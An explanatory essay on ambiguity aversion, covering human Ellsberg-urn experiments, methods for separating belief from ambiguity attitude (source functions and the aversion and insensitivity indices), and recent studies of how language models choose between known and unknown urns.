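Ellsberg called the behaviour of people who chose this way "deliberate and orderly" and said that many of them had no wish to follow Savage's postulates. Chen (2024) reports in *Is ambiguity aversion a preference?* that in a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, 80% of participants remained ambiguity-averse in hypothetical choices even after learning about the paradox. This makes it less likely that such choices are simple slips, although people can also defend a mistake after someone has explained it.

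Howard Raiffa made a case against the preference in the same year that Ellsberg's article appeared. Someone facing the unknown urn can flip a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on. If a share $x$ of the balls is red, the chance of winning is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}x + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-x) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

for every mixture. The coin turns the unknown urn into a 50% lottery, so there is no reason to pay extra for the known one. This argument assumes that the person treats the flip and the draw as a single gamble. Once the coin has landed, they hold an ordinary bet on red or black from the unknown urn, and someone who evaluates the bet at that point will dislike it as much as before.

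Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein argued in 2009 that Ellsberg choices come from rules of thumb that work well elsewhere but don't suit the urns. Chen suggests that one such rule is to avoid bets against someone who knows more. In most of these experiments someone knows the contents of the urn, and that person may be the one offering the bet. Stephen Morris showed in 1997 that even an agent with a single probability distribution can sensibly refuse both sides of a bet when the person offering it may know more.

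For example, suppose a participant considers red and black equally likely, but thinks there is a 25% chance that the experimenter has removed every ball of the colour the participant will bet on. The chance of winning is then $0.75 \times 0.5 = 37.5\%$ for either colour, so ordinary probabilities are enough to explain why a bet on the known urn is better. The suspicion is much less reasonable if participants choose the colour themselves after the urn has been filled, as they did in the experiment by Kuzmics and colleagues.

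To remove the experimenter's advantage, Chen had participants set the unknown odds for each other. In Zurich, 418 people each sent one of two symbols, such as a heart or a smiley, to everyone else in their session. They could then bet on a symbol, which won if most of the other participants had sent it, or on a fair coin. In 14 of the 16 sessions, they favoured the symbols over the coin. Chen then ran a version with real rewards, in which the symbols became balls in a virtual urn and a correct bet paid €4. Participants again leaned towards the symbols.

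These results don't show that ambiguity aversion vanished, because the symbols may have seemed more likely to win. Anyone who thinks one symbol is more popular than the other should bet on it instead of the coin. In one session of the paid version, 60% of participants sent the same arrow. Someone who guessed that share correctly, but reduced it by a tenth because it was uncertain, would still value the bet like a lottery with a 54% chance of winning. Chen acknowledges that the better odds that participants perceived could have outweighed slight ambiguity aversion, and that some may even have been attracted to ambiguity.

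Other attempts to remove the informed opponent have given mixed results. Chen Li, Uyanga Turmunkh and Peter Wakker found no ambiguity aversion when participants filled the urn. Oechssler and Roomets filled theirs with a device that bounced balls down a slope between irregularly placed nails, and most participants still avoided that urn. Chen objects that participants had been told the device was meant to make the contents unpredictable, and they may have taken this as a hint to avoid the urn. Caution about better-informed opponents probably explains some Ellsberg choices, but the evidence doesn't establish how many.

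### Avoiding bets that cannot be worse

If people avoid the unknown urn because it might contain few winning balls, they should stop avoiding it when no mixture of balls can leave them worse off. Kuzmics and colleagues tested this by adding two practice draws to their urn experiment. Before the draws, 27 students at Washington University in St. Louis chose which bet to place after each possible result: two greens, green then yellow, yellow then green, or two yellows. A winning bet paid \$10.

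The most popular plan, with 13 students, was to bet on green after two greens, yellow after two yellows, and white after a mixed result. It seems sensible, but another plan is better for every mixture that contains both colours. Let $\omega$ be the share of green balls. Each mixed order occurs with probability $\omega(1-\omega)$, so betting on white after both contributes

$$2\,\omega(1-\omega) \times 0.49 = 0.98\,\omega(1-\omega)$$

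to the overall chance of winning. Betting on green after green–yellow and on yellow after yellow–green contributes

$$\omega(1-\omega) \times \omega + \omega(1-\omega) \times (1-\omega) = \omega(1-\omega).$$

After a mixed result, both orders of the practice draws are equally likely, so the order works like Raiffa's coin and gives a 50% chance of winning instead of 49%.

In total, 18 of the 27 students chose a plan even though another was better under every possible mixture. The worst-case, Choquet and smooth models all rule out such choices. Of the 17 students who bet on white after both mixed results, 15 said they would also have chosen white without any practice draws. Kuzmics and colleagues infer that both choices have the same motive, which would mean that the standard models don't explain Ellsberg's original pattern either.

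However, the students gave up very little, because the better plan raises the chance of winning by at most half a percentage point, worth 5 cents on a \$10 prize. The better plan is also easy to overlook. Jabarian and Lazarus (2023) report in *A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox* that in an earlier version of the study, these choices became less common after participants watched explanatory videos, which suggests that at least some of the choices were mistakes. If the motive was the same in both situations, some ordinary Ellsberg choices may be mistakes too.

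Jabarian and Lazarus ran a larger test with a simpler gamble. The experimenter draws two balls from one urn, returning the first before drawing the second, and the participant wins \$3 if the colours match. With 50 red and 50 blue balls, the chance of winning is exactly 50%. With an unknown share $x$ of red balls, it is

$$x^2 + (1-x)^2 = \tfrac{1}{2} + 2\left(x - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2,$$

which is never below 50%. With 60 red balls out of 100, for example, it is 52%. The participant doesn't choose a colour, so the experimenter can't make the urn worse than an even mixture.

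The 708 participants, from a US sample representative in age and gender, stated the sure amount they considered as good as each gamble. They valued the known urn at 109.6 cents on average and the unknown one at 101.0 cents, and 44.6% valued the known urn more, which nearly all standard models rule out. In a further comparison, 54.9% of participants valued an ordinary one-ball bet on the known urn more than the two-ball gamble on the unknown urn.

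Because participants didn't choose directly between the urns, 44.6% only approximates the share who would pick the known one. People's answers to the same question varied, so someone who valued both urns equally could have given the known urn a higher value by chance. This noise doesn't explain the 8.5% difference between the averages, which was statistically significant.

Misunderstanding is a more serious concern. To check for it, Jabarian and Lazarus asked 179 of the participants to value the two-ball gamble after being told roughly how many of the urn's 100 balls were red. On average they valued it at 99 cents for 40 to 60 red balls, 132 cents for 60 to 100, and 208 cents for 95 to 100. Most people therefore understood that an uneven mixture helps when they know which colour is more common. It is less certain that they understood it helps just as much when they don't know the colour.

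They may also have disliked the gamble because it was complicated. Another 158 participants valued a bet on an urn whose mixture would be drawn at random, with all 101 possibilities equally likely. The chance of drawing the right colour from it is 50%, but working that out takes a calculation. The people who marked this bet down most, compared with a simple 50% bet, also tended to mark down the two-ball gamble on the unknown urn. The correlation was 0.95 after correcting for measurement error. Measuring both markdowns from the same simple bet raises the correlation somewhat, but Yoram Halevy had found a similar connection in 2007. The connection was much weaker in a 2015 experiment that Kuzmics and colleagues cite. Jabarian and Lazarus conclude that aversion to ambiguity may be difficult to separate from aversion to complexity.

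### Spreading money across unknown states

Choices between urns usually show only whether someone is ambiguity-averse. Dembo and colleagues used purchases to measure how well different models fit each person. In an experiment by David Ahn and others, 154 people each divided 50 budgets between three claims, each paying one token in a different state. One state had a known probability of one third, and the other two had unknown probabilities that summed to two thirds. These are the same odds as in Ellsberg's three-colour urn, so the states can be called red, black and yellow.

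Ellsberg's pattern can appear in these purchases. Suppose black claims are cheapest and yellow claims are most expensive, but the person buys more red claims than black ones. With a single probability distribution, this makes sense only if black has a probability below one third. If the person also buys more red than yellow after the prices of black and yellow are swapped, yellow's probability must be below one third too, so the two can't add to two thirds. A person can also avoid ambiguity by buying equal amounts of black and yellow, since the payoff is then the same whichever of them occurs. One participant did nearly this in almost every choice.

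Hardly anyone's 50 choices fit a model perfectly, so Dembo and colleagues calculated how far every budget would have to shrink before the choices fit. A score of 0.9 means the person wasted up to 10% of the budget through choices inconsistent with the model.

| Model | Participants scoring above 0.9 |
|---|---|
| Expected utility with equal probabilities | 28.6% |
| Weighted average of worst and best case | 39.6% |
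| Equal probabilities, without requiring expected utility | 44.8% |
| The better of the previous two for each person | 50.0% |
| Any model that respects the known chances and treats black and yellow alike | 68.2% |

More flexible models always fit at least as well, so some of this improvement was guaranteed. To test whether flexibility explained all of it, the researchers simulated people whose departures from equal probabilities were random. Allowing several probability distributions improved the fit more for the real participants than for the simulated ones, which is evidence that some of the real participants were reacting to ambiguity.

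The typical effect was mild. The best-fitting values of $\alpha$ were concentrated just above 0.5, the value at which the weighted-average model becomes expected utility. At $\alpha = 0.55$, a person gives a weight of 0.367 to whichever of black and yellow pays less and 0.300 to the one that pays more, instead of one third to each. Choices also fit expected utility about as well as the choices of 168 people in a separate experiment who knew that all three states were equally likely, so much of the inconsistency in people's choices evidently has nothing to do with unknown probabilities.

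The participants also differed. The weighted-average model was the better fit for 42.9%, and a model with equal probabilities but without expected utility was the better fit for 44.8%. Adjusting everyone's bets for the same degree of ambiguity aversion would therefore misstate the beliefs of many people who showed little sign of it.

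## Separating belief from ambiguity aversion in measured choices

Suppose a model states a 50% probability that a ball drawn from an urn will be red and a 50% probability that it will be black, without knowing how many balls of each colour the urn contains. In other conversations, the experimenter finds its matching probability for a bet on each colour. The two results are more informative together than separately:

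| Red | Black | Total | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | The model bets on its stated probabilities |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | It considers the colours equally likely but dislikes unknown probabilities |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | It bets on a belief other than the one it stated |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | It considers red less likely than it stated, and also dislikes unknown probabilities |

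An experimenter who measured only the matching probability for red and found 0.4 couldn't tell whether the model disliked the unknown urn or believed that red was 40% likely. In the second case, its matching probability for black would be 0.6.

The same confusion can make an agent look fond of ambiguity. *Measuring Ambiguity Attitudes for All (Natural) Events* (Baillon, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes someone who would rather win \$100 if the price of copper rises by at least 0.01% tomorrow than if a fair coin lands heads. This person may simply think such a rise is more than 50% likely.

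A bet on "no disease" also helps explain the invented kidney result, in which a model stated a 60% probability of disease but treated a bet on disease like a 45% lottery. The matching probability for "no disease" should be 55% if the model's belief in disease is 45% and it is neutral toward ambiguity, but 30% if its belief is 60% and it reduces every unstated probability by a quarter.

Finding 0.30 would still not prove that the model believes disease is 60% likely. It could believe that disease is 65% likely but respond only half as strongly as it should to differences in likelihood. For example, it might value a bet at 0.125 plus half the probability of winning, which gives 0.45 for disease and 0.30 for no disease. Economists call this ambiguity insensitivity. It can occur even when the two matching probabilities add to one. An agent that values bets at 0.25 plus half the probability of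 winning would produce the 0.3 and 0.7 in the table if it believed that red was 10% likely and black 90%.

### Two indices from three events

Measuring insensitivity takes at least three events. In the published version of their paper, Baillon, Huang and colleagues (2018) introduced one index for aversion and another for insensitivity, neither of which requires the experimenter to know the agent's beliefs. Their experiment used bets on the Amsterdam stock index, with a prize of €20. One set of events was a fall of more than 0.2%, a change of at most 0.2% in either direction, and a rise of more than 0.2%. The experimenter finds a matching probability for each event and for each combination of two. Here are some invented results for a language model:

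| Event | Matching probability of the event | Matching probability of the other two combined |
|---|---|---|
| Fall | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Little change | 0.23 | 0.62 |
| Rise | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Average | $s = 0.30$ | $c = 0.55$ |

The indices are

$$b = 1 - c - s = 1 - 0.55 - 0.30 = 0.15$$

for ambiguity aversion and

$$a = 3\left(\tfrac{1}{3} - (c - s)\right) = 3\left(\tfrac{1}{3} - 0.25\right) = 0.25$$

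for insensitivity.

An agent that treats its own probabilities like known chances scores zero on both measures. Its probabilities for the three events add to one, so $s = 1/3$. Each event belongs to two of the three combinations, so $c = 2/3$. These averages are the same whether the agent gives a rise a probability of 10% or 80%, so the experimenter doesn't need to know that probability.

With $b = 0.15$, the model's six matching probabilities are on average 7.5 percentage points (half of $b$) below its beliefs. With $a = 0.25$, its matching probabilities reflect only three quarters of any difference in likelihood, so an event that it considers 10 points more likely has a matching probability only 7.5 points higher. At the maximum, $a = 1$, an agent values combinations of two events no more highly than single events.

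Baillon and colleagues interpret aversion as a matter of motivation and insensitivity as a matter of understanding. They tested this by putting people under time pressure to limit their thinking, and report that the results supported their interpretation. *Ambiguity Attitudes in a Large Representative Sample* (Dimmock, Kouwenberg and Wakker, 2016) found that people with higher insensitivity were less likely to own stocks or a private business, whereas aversion was only weakly related to owning stocks. The two indices therefore seem to capture different things in people, but it isn't clear that the same explanations apply to a language model.

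The method uses three events, so the experimenter must split one of the answers to a yes-or-no question. For the kidney patient, the events could be no disease, mild disease and severe disease. The method also works with more than three events. Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2021), in *Belief hedges*, prove that the experimenter can ignore beliefs if every possible outcome belongs to exactly half of the events and the total size of the events containing it is the same for every outcome. They recommend matching each basic event and its complement, so six basic events would require 12 matching probabilities.

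### From a matching probability to a belief

A source function turns an agent's probability for an event from a given source into its matching probability. The simplest version is a straight line for every event that is neither impossible nor certain:

$$w(p) = \tau + \sigma p.$$

Substituting this into the indices gives $a = 1 - \sigma$ and $b = 1 - 2\tau - \sigma$. For the stock index results, $\sigma = 0.75$ and $\tau = 0.05$, so

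$$w(p) = 0.05 + 0.75p.$$

The model's matching probability for a rise was 0.35. Reversing the function gives a belief of

$$p = \frac{0.35 - 0.05}{0.75} = 0.40.$$

If the model stated a 40% probability of a rise, its choices are consistent with that statement, despite the five-point gap from 35%. If it stated 55%, the correction would reduce the gap only from 20 points to 15, so ambiguity aversion would not fully explain it.

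The same function makes the model favour unknown probabilities when an event is unlikely. The line crosses $w(p) = p$ at 20%, so the model would treat an event it considered 10% likely like a 12.5% lottery. *Belief hedges* describes a similar pattern in people, who often avoid ambiguity when betting on likely events but seek it with unlikely ones. So if a model bets as if rare events were more likely than it states, the cause may be the same insensitivity that makes it bet too little on likely events.

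Using both sides of each bet removes $\tau$ from the calculation:

$$p = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{m(E) - m(\text{not } E)}{2\sigma},$$

where $m$ is the matching probability. For a rise, this is $0.5 + (0.35 - 0.50)/1.5 = 0.40$ again. The corresponding beliefs are 36% for a fall and 24% for little change. It is no surprise that the three add to 100%, because the formula guarantees it. A more useful check is that the two matching probabilities in each row of the table should have the same total, $2\tau + \sigma$. Here all three totals are 0.85, as a single straight line requires.

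The experimenter shouldn't estimate the function by comparing matching probabilities with stated ones. A model that states 80% but bets on a belief of 65% would then look more averse to ambiguity than it is, and the correction would hide the mismatch the test is meant to detect. The indices avoid this problem because they use only choices.

The correction adds little sampling error when insensitivity is mild. Suppose each of the six matching probabilities has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points, as in the invented kidney experiment with 240 conversations. If the errors are independent, the corrected belief of 40% has a standard error of about one point. With $a = 0.75$, it would be about three points. As $a$ approaches one, the choices depend so little on belief that it can't be recovered from them.

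### What the correction assumes

*Source Theory* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues, 2025) gave a formal foundation to the method of using different functions for different sources, which researchers had used for years. The theory requires a uniform source, in which some probability distribution captures everything about the events that matters to the agent's choices. Two events with equal probability then have the same matching probability. *Source Theory* uses "source function" for the weight an event receives in a decision and "pmatcher" for the function that gives matching probabilities. The two are the same if the agent maximizes expected utility when chances are known.

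Even in a uniform source, the recovered probability isn't necessarily a belief in the ordinary sense. In a 2023 draft of *Source Theory*, Baillon and colleagues allow that it may be "a mathematical device without any particular interpretation". A corrected 40% shows that the model chooses like an agent with that probability and the estimated function. Agreement with a stated 40% is evidence that the statement and the choices come from the same estimate, but that inference isn't part of the theory.

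A function estimated for one source of uncertainty may not work for another. In one study, basketball fans avoided ambiguity when betting on Ellsberg's urns but preferred it when betting on basketball games. An experimenter can't assume that a function estimated from a model's bets on the Amsterdam stock index will correct its bets on kidney disease.

A single source of uncertainty sometimes needs more than one function. In *Belief hedges*, Baillon and colleagues number the balls in Ellsberg's three-colour urn from 1 to 90, starting with the 30 red ones. If the three events are red, odd numbers above 30 and even numbers above 30, every chance is known and both indices should be zero. If the events are the three colours, the indices detect ambiguity. The worst-case agent, whose matching probabilities were 0.333 for red and 0.200 for each other colour, has an aversion index of about 0.18 and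 an insensitivity index of zero. The straight line with those indices would convert the matching probability for red into a belief of 42%, although the agent knows the chance of red is one third.

The totals show this error. The matching probabilities for red and "not red" add to 1, but those for black and "not black" add to only 0.733, so a single straight line can't fit both pairs.

A source can also be uniform without having a straight-line function. The 2023 draft gives the fitted curve for one participant in the 2011 study of sources, who bet on the French CAC 40 stock index:

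$$w(p) = e^{-1.17\,(-\ln p)^{0.32}}.$$

This person treated a belief of 10% like a 22% lottery and a belief of 90% like a 57% lottery. For this person, a matching probability of 0.35 would imply a belief of 49%, compared with 40% for the invented model. One person with such strong distortion can't establish what is typical, but the example shows how much the correction depends on estimating the function for each agent.

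Straight-line approximations are least reliable for rare events. Baillon and Emirmahmutoglu (2018), in *Zooming in on Ambiguity Attitudes*, found that people gave very unlikely events too much weight, especially when those events stood alone rather than as part of a larger event. *Belief hedges* recommends using events with probabilities between 5% and 95%. Suppose a model's stated probability of a disaster is 1% and its matching probability is 6%. The invented function gives a belief of 1.3%, but a one-point error in the matching probability would change that to zero or 2.7%.

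The function may also depend on the stakes. Ozbek (2026), in *Utility-Level-Dependent Ambiguity*, develops a theory in which an event's weight changes with how good the agent considers the whole gamble. Suppose the agent would be indifferent between keeping a utility of $v$ and taking a gamble that raises it by $x$ if the event happens and lowers it by $y$ otherwise. The event's weight at that level is

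$$\frac{y}{x+y}.$$

If the agent accepts a possible loss of 7 for a possible gain of 13 when $v = 50$, the weight is 0.35. If it accepts a loss of 8 for a gain of 12 when $v = 80$, the weight is 0.40. Source theory is one of the models that require these weights to be equal. Ozbek cites experimental evidence against this requirement, including a 2019 experiment by Baillon and Laetitia Placido, which found substantial evidence that people become less averse to ambiguity as they become better off.

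An experimenter can limit this problem by keeping the prizes and any starting balance the same when estimating the function and when testing the model's statements. This doesn't remove the problem entirely, because a bet on a likely event is worth more than a bet on an unlikely one, even with equal prizes. Still, the 2023 draft cites two studies in which source functions predicted people's choices better than other theories of ambiguity, so a fixed function can be a useful approximation even if it isn't exact.

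### A range of probabilities

The same choices could come from an agent that has no single probability. Von Gaudecker, Wogrolly and Zimpelmann (2022), in the online appendix to *The Distribution of Ambiguity Attitudes*, derive the straight line from a range of probabilities instead of a distorted response to one. The agent starts with a reference probability $P$ for each event, but considers any distribution that gives every event at least $(1-\delta)P$. Because this minimum also applies to the event's complement, the event's probability can be anything from

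$$(1-\delta)P \quad \text{to} \quad (1-\delta)P + \delta.$$

If the agent follows the weighted-average model, with a weight of $\gamma$ on the lowest probability, its matching probability is

$$(1-\gamma)\delta + (1-\delta)P.$$

With $\delta = 0.25$ and $\gamma = 0.8$, the matching probability is $0.05 + 0.75P$, the same function estimated from the stock index bets. For a rise in the index, the reference probability is 40% and the range is 30% to 55%. The weighted average is $0.8 \times 0.30 + 0.2 \times 0.55 = 0.35$, which equals the observed matching probability.

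A model like this would have no obviously correct answer when asked for one number. It could state its reference probability of 40% or the middle of its range, 42.5%. If it stated 50%, the source function would indicate a 10-point mismatch, even though 50% is also in its range and the question forced it to misreport that range as one number. Agreement is also weaker evidence under this interpretation, because a stated 40% doesn't show how uncertain the model is about the probability.

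Choices can rule out some versions of this explanation. A purely worst-case agent couldn't have produced the invented results, because its matching probability for each event would be the lowest probability it considers for that event. If a fall is at least 32% likely and little change is at least 23% likely, one or the other must be at least 55% likely, but the matching probability for the combination was only 0.50.

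No bet with one prize can distinguish the weighted-average agent from an agent with a single probability and the same source function, because the two have identical matching probabilities for every event. The experimenter could ask the model, in a separate conversation, for the lowest and highest reasonable probabilities of the event. An answer of 30% to 55% would support the range interpretation, while 39% to 41% would count against it. But this range is also a stated answer, so it may be no better connected to the model's choices than the original 40%.

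Another test is to give the model relevant data about the stock index. If the model has a range of probabilities because it lacks data, this should narrow the range and reduce insensitivity. If insensitivity falls when the model reasons for longer without new data, the cause is more likely to be difficulty processing the question. The 2023 draft of *Source Theory* makes a similar distinction for people, whose insensitivity depends on cognitive ability as well as on how vague the information is.

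### Other reasons to avoid the bet

A general aversion to gambling might make a model refuse the original kidney bet, but it doesn't affect matching, where both options are gambles. An aversion to betting on stocks or disease, or to long descriptions, does affect matching because only one option has these features. Either aversion can lower the matching probabilities on each side of a question and look like ambiguity aversion. A preference for the first option can do the same if the lottery always comes first. If this preference lowered all six matching probabilities by three percentage points, it would increase $b$ by 0.06 and leave $a$ unchanged.

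One control keeps the subject and wording of the bet but gives the model the probability. The prompt could describe 100 equally likely simulated trading days, 40 of which have a rise of more than 0.2%, and offer a bet on one day drawn at random. If the model still treats this bet like a lottery with a 35% chance of winning, it isn't reacting to an unknown probability.

Another control is a two-stage urn with known chances, which tests whether complexity explains the result, as it may partly have done in Jabarian and Lazarus's two-ball experiment. A fair coin chooses between two urns, and the experimenter then draws a ball from the chosen one:

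| Urn | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 52 | 28 | 20 |
| Tails | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| Overall chance | 36% | 24% | 40% |

These overall chances equal the model's corrected probabilities for a fall, little change and a rise. The experimenter can describe the urns at the same length as the stock index and measure both indices the same way. If the aversion index is 0.09 for the urns and 0.15 for the stock index, complexity could account for more than half of the apparent ambiguity aversion. If the aversion index for the urns is close to zero, complexity is a poor explanation.

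Source theory assumes that an agent treats all known chances alike, but according to the 2023 draft, people have violated this assumption when the events involved complex arithmetic.

It is less clear that the experimenter should subtract the urn result from the stock result. If an agent described by the smooth model treats a mixture chosen by a coin like an unknown one, it will dislike the two-stage urn for the same reason it dislikes ambiguity, and subtraction would remove part of the effect the experimenter wants to measure. To test whether length matters, the experimenter can add a long description of a single urn with 36 red, 24 black and 40 yellow balls. If the language model values bets on that urn at the stated chances but undervalues bets on the two-stage urn, length doesn't explain the difference, but either difficult arithmetic or a dislike of uncertainty about the mixture still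 could.

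## Ambiguity aversion in language models

Language models given Ellsberg's two-urn problem often choose the known urn nearly every time. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave the problem to twelve models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Each model chose between an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls and an urn with an unknown mixture, first with a \$20 prize for drawing red and then with a \$20 prize for drawing black.

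The researchers asked each model the question 100 times. The study's four main models, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B, chose the known urn for both colours every time. None of the study's 15 other psychology questions got the typical human answer from all four models every time.

Bini and colleagues also found that, across six questions about preferences, newer large models gave the typical human answer about 27 percentage points more often than older ones. Larger models also gave it more often than smaller ones of the same generation, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. These averages include questions about losses, small probabilities and impatience, so they don't establish that ambiguity aversion increased.

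### Ties and the order of the urns

Because both colours paid, a belief that one colour was rare can't explain the results. The choices are still compatible with expected utility, since a model that assigns the colours equal probability is indifferent between the urns. Kuzmics and colleagues introduced a slightly worse known urn to break this tie, but Bini and colleagues used Ellsberg's original version, which doesn't include it.

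The prompt always listed the known urn first, so a model with a habit of taking the first option would choose that urn in every tie. *Do Language Models Mix?* found the same habit in much newer models.

The models also answered for both colours in a single reply. Bini and colleagues told them to treat the two scenarios as completely separate, but each model's choice for red was still in the context window when it chose for black, so the two choices are not independent.

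A model may choose the known urn in all 100 calls without strongly preferring it, because of the sampling settings. Bini and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of tokens is, to 0.5. This squares the odds between two tokens. They also report a cutoff that keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a total probability of 90%. Suppose a model's token probabilities favour the known urn by slightly more than 3 to 1, or just over 75%. The temperature setting raises these odds to more than 9 to 1, which puts the known urn's probability above 90%. If the software applies the temperature before the cutoff, it then discards the other answer, and the model chooses the known urn every time. A perfect score therefore doesn't show that these models have a much stronger preference than people, slightly more than half of whom are ambiguity-averse in a typical experiment.

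### When only red wins

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested open models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 families, including some that could reason before answering. In one prompt, the models chose between an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls and an urn with 50 red and black balls in an unspecified ratio, and drawing red won \$30. The researchers randomized the order of the urns and varied the size of the prize and the wording. Most of the models chose the urn with the known ratio nearly every time, which Tak and colleagues describe as far stronger ambiguity aversion than people typically show.

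Olmo 3 7B Instruct seemed neutral between the urns at first, but its choices mostly depended on the order of the options. If the order had been fixed, this effect could have looked like a strong preference for one urn.

Only red paid in this experiment, so a model that considered red less likely in the unknown urn would also choose the known one. If a model gave red a 47.5% chance in the unknown urn, a bet paying \$30 on red would be worth \$14.25 on average, compared with \$15 for the known urn. This 5% difference is about the smallest that Tak and colleagues used when they offered models a choice between a sure amount and a gamble with known odds. In those choices Qwen3-4B, their main model, switched sharply to whichever option had the higher expected value. A model that sensitive could choose the known urn almost every time because it considered red slightly less likely in the unknown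 one.

The prize is the only difference between red and black in the prompt, but a model might suspect that whoever filled the urn left out balls of the winning colour. Offering the prize on black in another conversation would detect a fixed belief that red is rare, but not a suspicion that whichever colour wins is rare.

Tak and colleagues found that models answering without reasoning often chose a gamble over a sure amount at nearly the same rate, whatever the gamble was worth. If such a model still takes the known urn nearly every time, a slight doubt about drawing red is a poor explanation, because the small difference in expected value would barely affect its choice. The model is probably reacting to how the options are described.

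Bini and colleagues offered bets on both colours but never changed the order, while Tak and colleagues changed the order but offered bets only on red. The two experiments had no models in common, so their results can't be combined to show that any one model chooses the known urn for both colours and in both orders.

### Making a model sad

In people, sadness can reduce ambiguity aversion, and Tak and colleagues tested whether it would do the same in language models. In one method, they prompted the model to act as if it were sad. In the other, known as steering, they added a vector associated with sadness to the model's internal activations while it generated its answer.

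The prompt slightly increased Qwen3-4B's preference for the known urn, contrary to the human result. Steering reduced the preference in Qwen3-4B and in the reasoning version of Olmo 3 7B, and a stronger vector had a larger effect on Qwen3-4B. The effect was greatest when the prize was large. Qwen3-8B's choices were erratic and differed considerably depending on whether it reasoned first.

A smaller preference for the known urn could mean that the model has become neutral towards ambiguity, or that it is choosing more randomly, since a model that chooses at random also takes the known urn half the time. Strong steering had a similar effect in choices with known odds, where it made Qwen3-4B less responsive to expected value. The experimenter could check for this by including choices where one urn is clearly better, such as 25 red balls out of 50 against at least 40 out of 50. A neutral model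 would take the second urn every time, so frequent failures to do so would suggest random choice.

### Thirty urns and one measure of sensitivity

Helzner (2026), in *From Insurance to Urns*, used a wider range of gambles to study GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. There were 30 urns in three tiers:

| Tier | Gambles | What the model knows about the urn |
|---|---|---|
| No ambiguity | 8 | Every ball count, such as 40 red, 30 blue, 20 green and 10 white |
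| Moderate ambiguity | 12 | Limits on some counts, such as at least 15 black and at least 15 yellow among 60 balls |
| High ambiguity | 10 | The count of one colour, such as 30 red among 90 balls |

Each gamble paid between \$0 and \$3, depending on the colour drawn. Each model first wrote an assessment of every gamble. It then chose among two to four gambles in each of 100 problems, which Helzner presented in three orders. Repeating this at five temperatures gave 1,500 choices per model.

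Helzner's aim was to measure how closely the choices follow expected utility. If gamble $r$ has expected utility $\eta_r$, his statistical model gives the probability of choosing it as

$$P(r) = \frac{e^{\alpha \eta_r}}{\sum_s e^{\alpha \eta_s}},$$

where the sum covers every gamble on offer. This $\alpha$ is a measure of sensitivity and has nothing to do with the weight on the worst case in the weighted-average model. At $\alpha = 0$ the choices are random, and as $\alpha$ grows the agent increasingly picks the gamble with the highest expected utility.

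For GPT-4o on the urns, *Temperature and SEU Sensitivity* (2026) reports a median sensitivity estimate of 110 at a temperature of 0 and 52 at a temperature of 1.5. If two gambles differ in expected utility by 0.02, the model would choose the better one about 90% of the time at the lower temperature and 74% at the higher. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no comparable decline, but its temperatures only went up to 1.0. GPT-4o's estimates fell most clearly above that point, which makes the two models harder to compare.

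Helzner warns that the study does not test for ambiguity aversion. His statistical model assumes that the agent has a single probability for each outcome of every gamble, including the ambiguous ones. It also combines all three tiers into one estimate, so it can't separate a reaction to ambiguity from a general tendency to choose inconsistently.

A single-probability model could hide ambiguity aversion. Suppose an agent treats black and yellow in Ellsberg's three-colour urn as if each had a 20% chance, like the worst-case agent described earlier. One gamble pays \$3 only on black, and another pays \$3 only on yellow. The model can fit the agent's choices by giving each gamble a 20% chance of paying \$3. Because it estimates the probabilities for each gamble separately, it does not require the chances of red, black and yellow to add to one. The agent would then appear to follow expected utility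 closely, and $\alpha$ could be high despite the ambiguity aversion.

Inspecting the fitted probabilities wouldn't reliably reveal this. In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, Helzner (2026) found that realistic numbers of choices only weakly determined beliefs and utilities, even when they gave a good estimate of $\alpha$. Estimating $\alpha$ separately for each tier wouldn't be enough either, because a lower value for the ambiguous gambles could simply mean noisier choices. A better test would compare pairs of gambles that are identical except that the payouts on two colours are swapped.

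### Preference, recall or habit

A model could have learned to prefer known chances from human writing, or from people's ratings of its answers. Bini and colleagues suggest that training on such ratings may partly explain why larger and newer models give more human answers to questions about preferences. If so, one might expect models that prefer the known urn to share other human preferences. But Tak and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B showed little sign of giving losses more weight than gains, and that it weighted outcomes almost in proportion to their stated probabilities. Its selling price for an object was also lower than its buying price, whereas people usually show the reverse. Two larger models, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B, never gave the typical human answer to the question about losses. A general tendency to imitate people therefore doesn't explain the urn results well, though a model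 could have learned this one preference without the others.

A model trained on many accounts of Ellsberg's experiment could also recognize the puzzle and give the answer that people reportedly give. Bini and colleagues' prompt uses the standard urns, two colours and numbers, and one of Tak and colleagues' prompts labels the options "Known urn" and "Unknown urn".

Another experiment by Bini and colleagues makes this more plausible. They told models to act as rational investors, gave them a summary of Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's findings about human choice, and instructed them to avoid the mistakes it described. On three questions about gambles, the models gave rational answers about 29 percentage points less often than when they were only told to act as rational investors. The summary may have led the models to choose as people do, even though they were told not to. Recalling a description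 of Ellsberg's experiment could have a similar effect, but Bini and colleagues didn't try this with the urn question.

Models that recognize a famous puzzle don't always give the usual human answer, however. All four main models consistently answered the "Linda problem" correctly, whereas people often judge that a woman is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. The models may treat this problem differently from Ellsberg's urns because textbooks call the usual answer to the Linda problem an error, while experts disagree about the urns. As Helzner explains, many psychologists regard the usual choices in Ellsberg's problem as a bias, but Ellsberg thought they could be reasonable. The philosopher Isaac Levi argued that people who choose this way may have no complete ranking of the bets, in which case their choices don't express a preference.

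Alternatively, models may favour options with stated numbers. This would fit an experiment in which Wang, Lin and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini took a 5% chance of \$100 more often than a "possible" \$100, although the numerical option always came first. A model might use stated numbers only to break ties, and choose the unknown urn if it offered slightly better odds.

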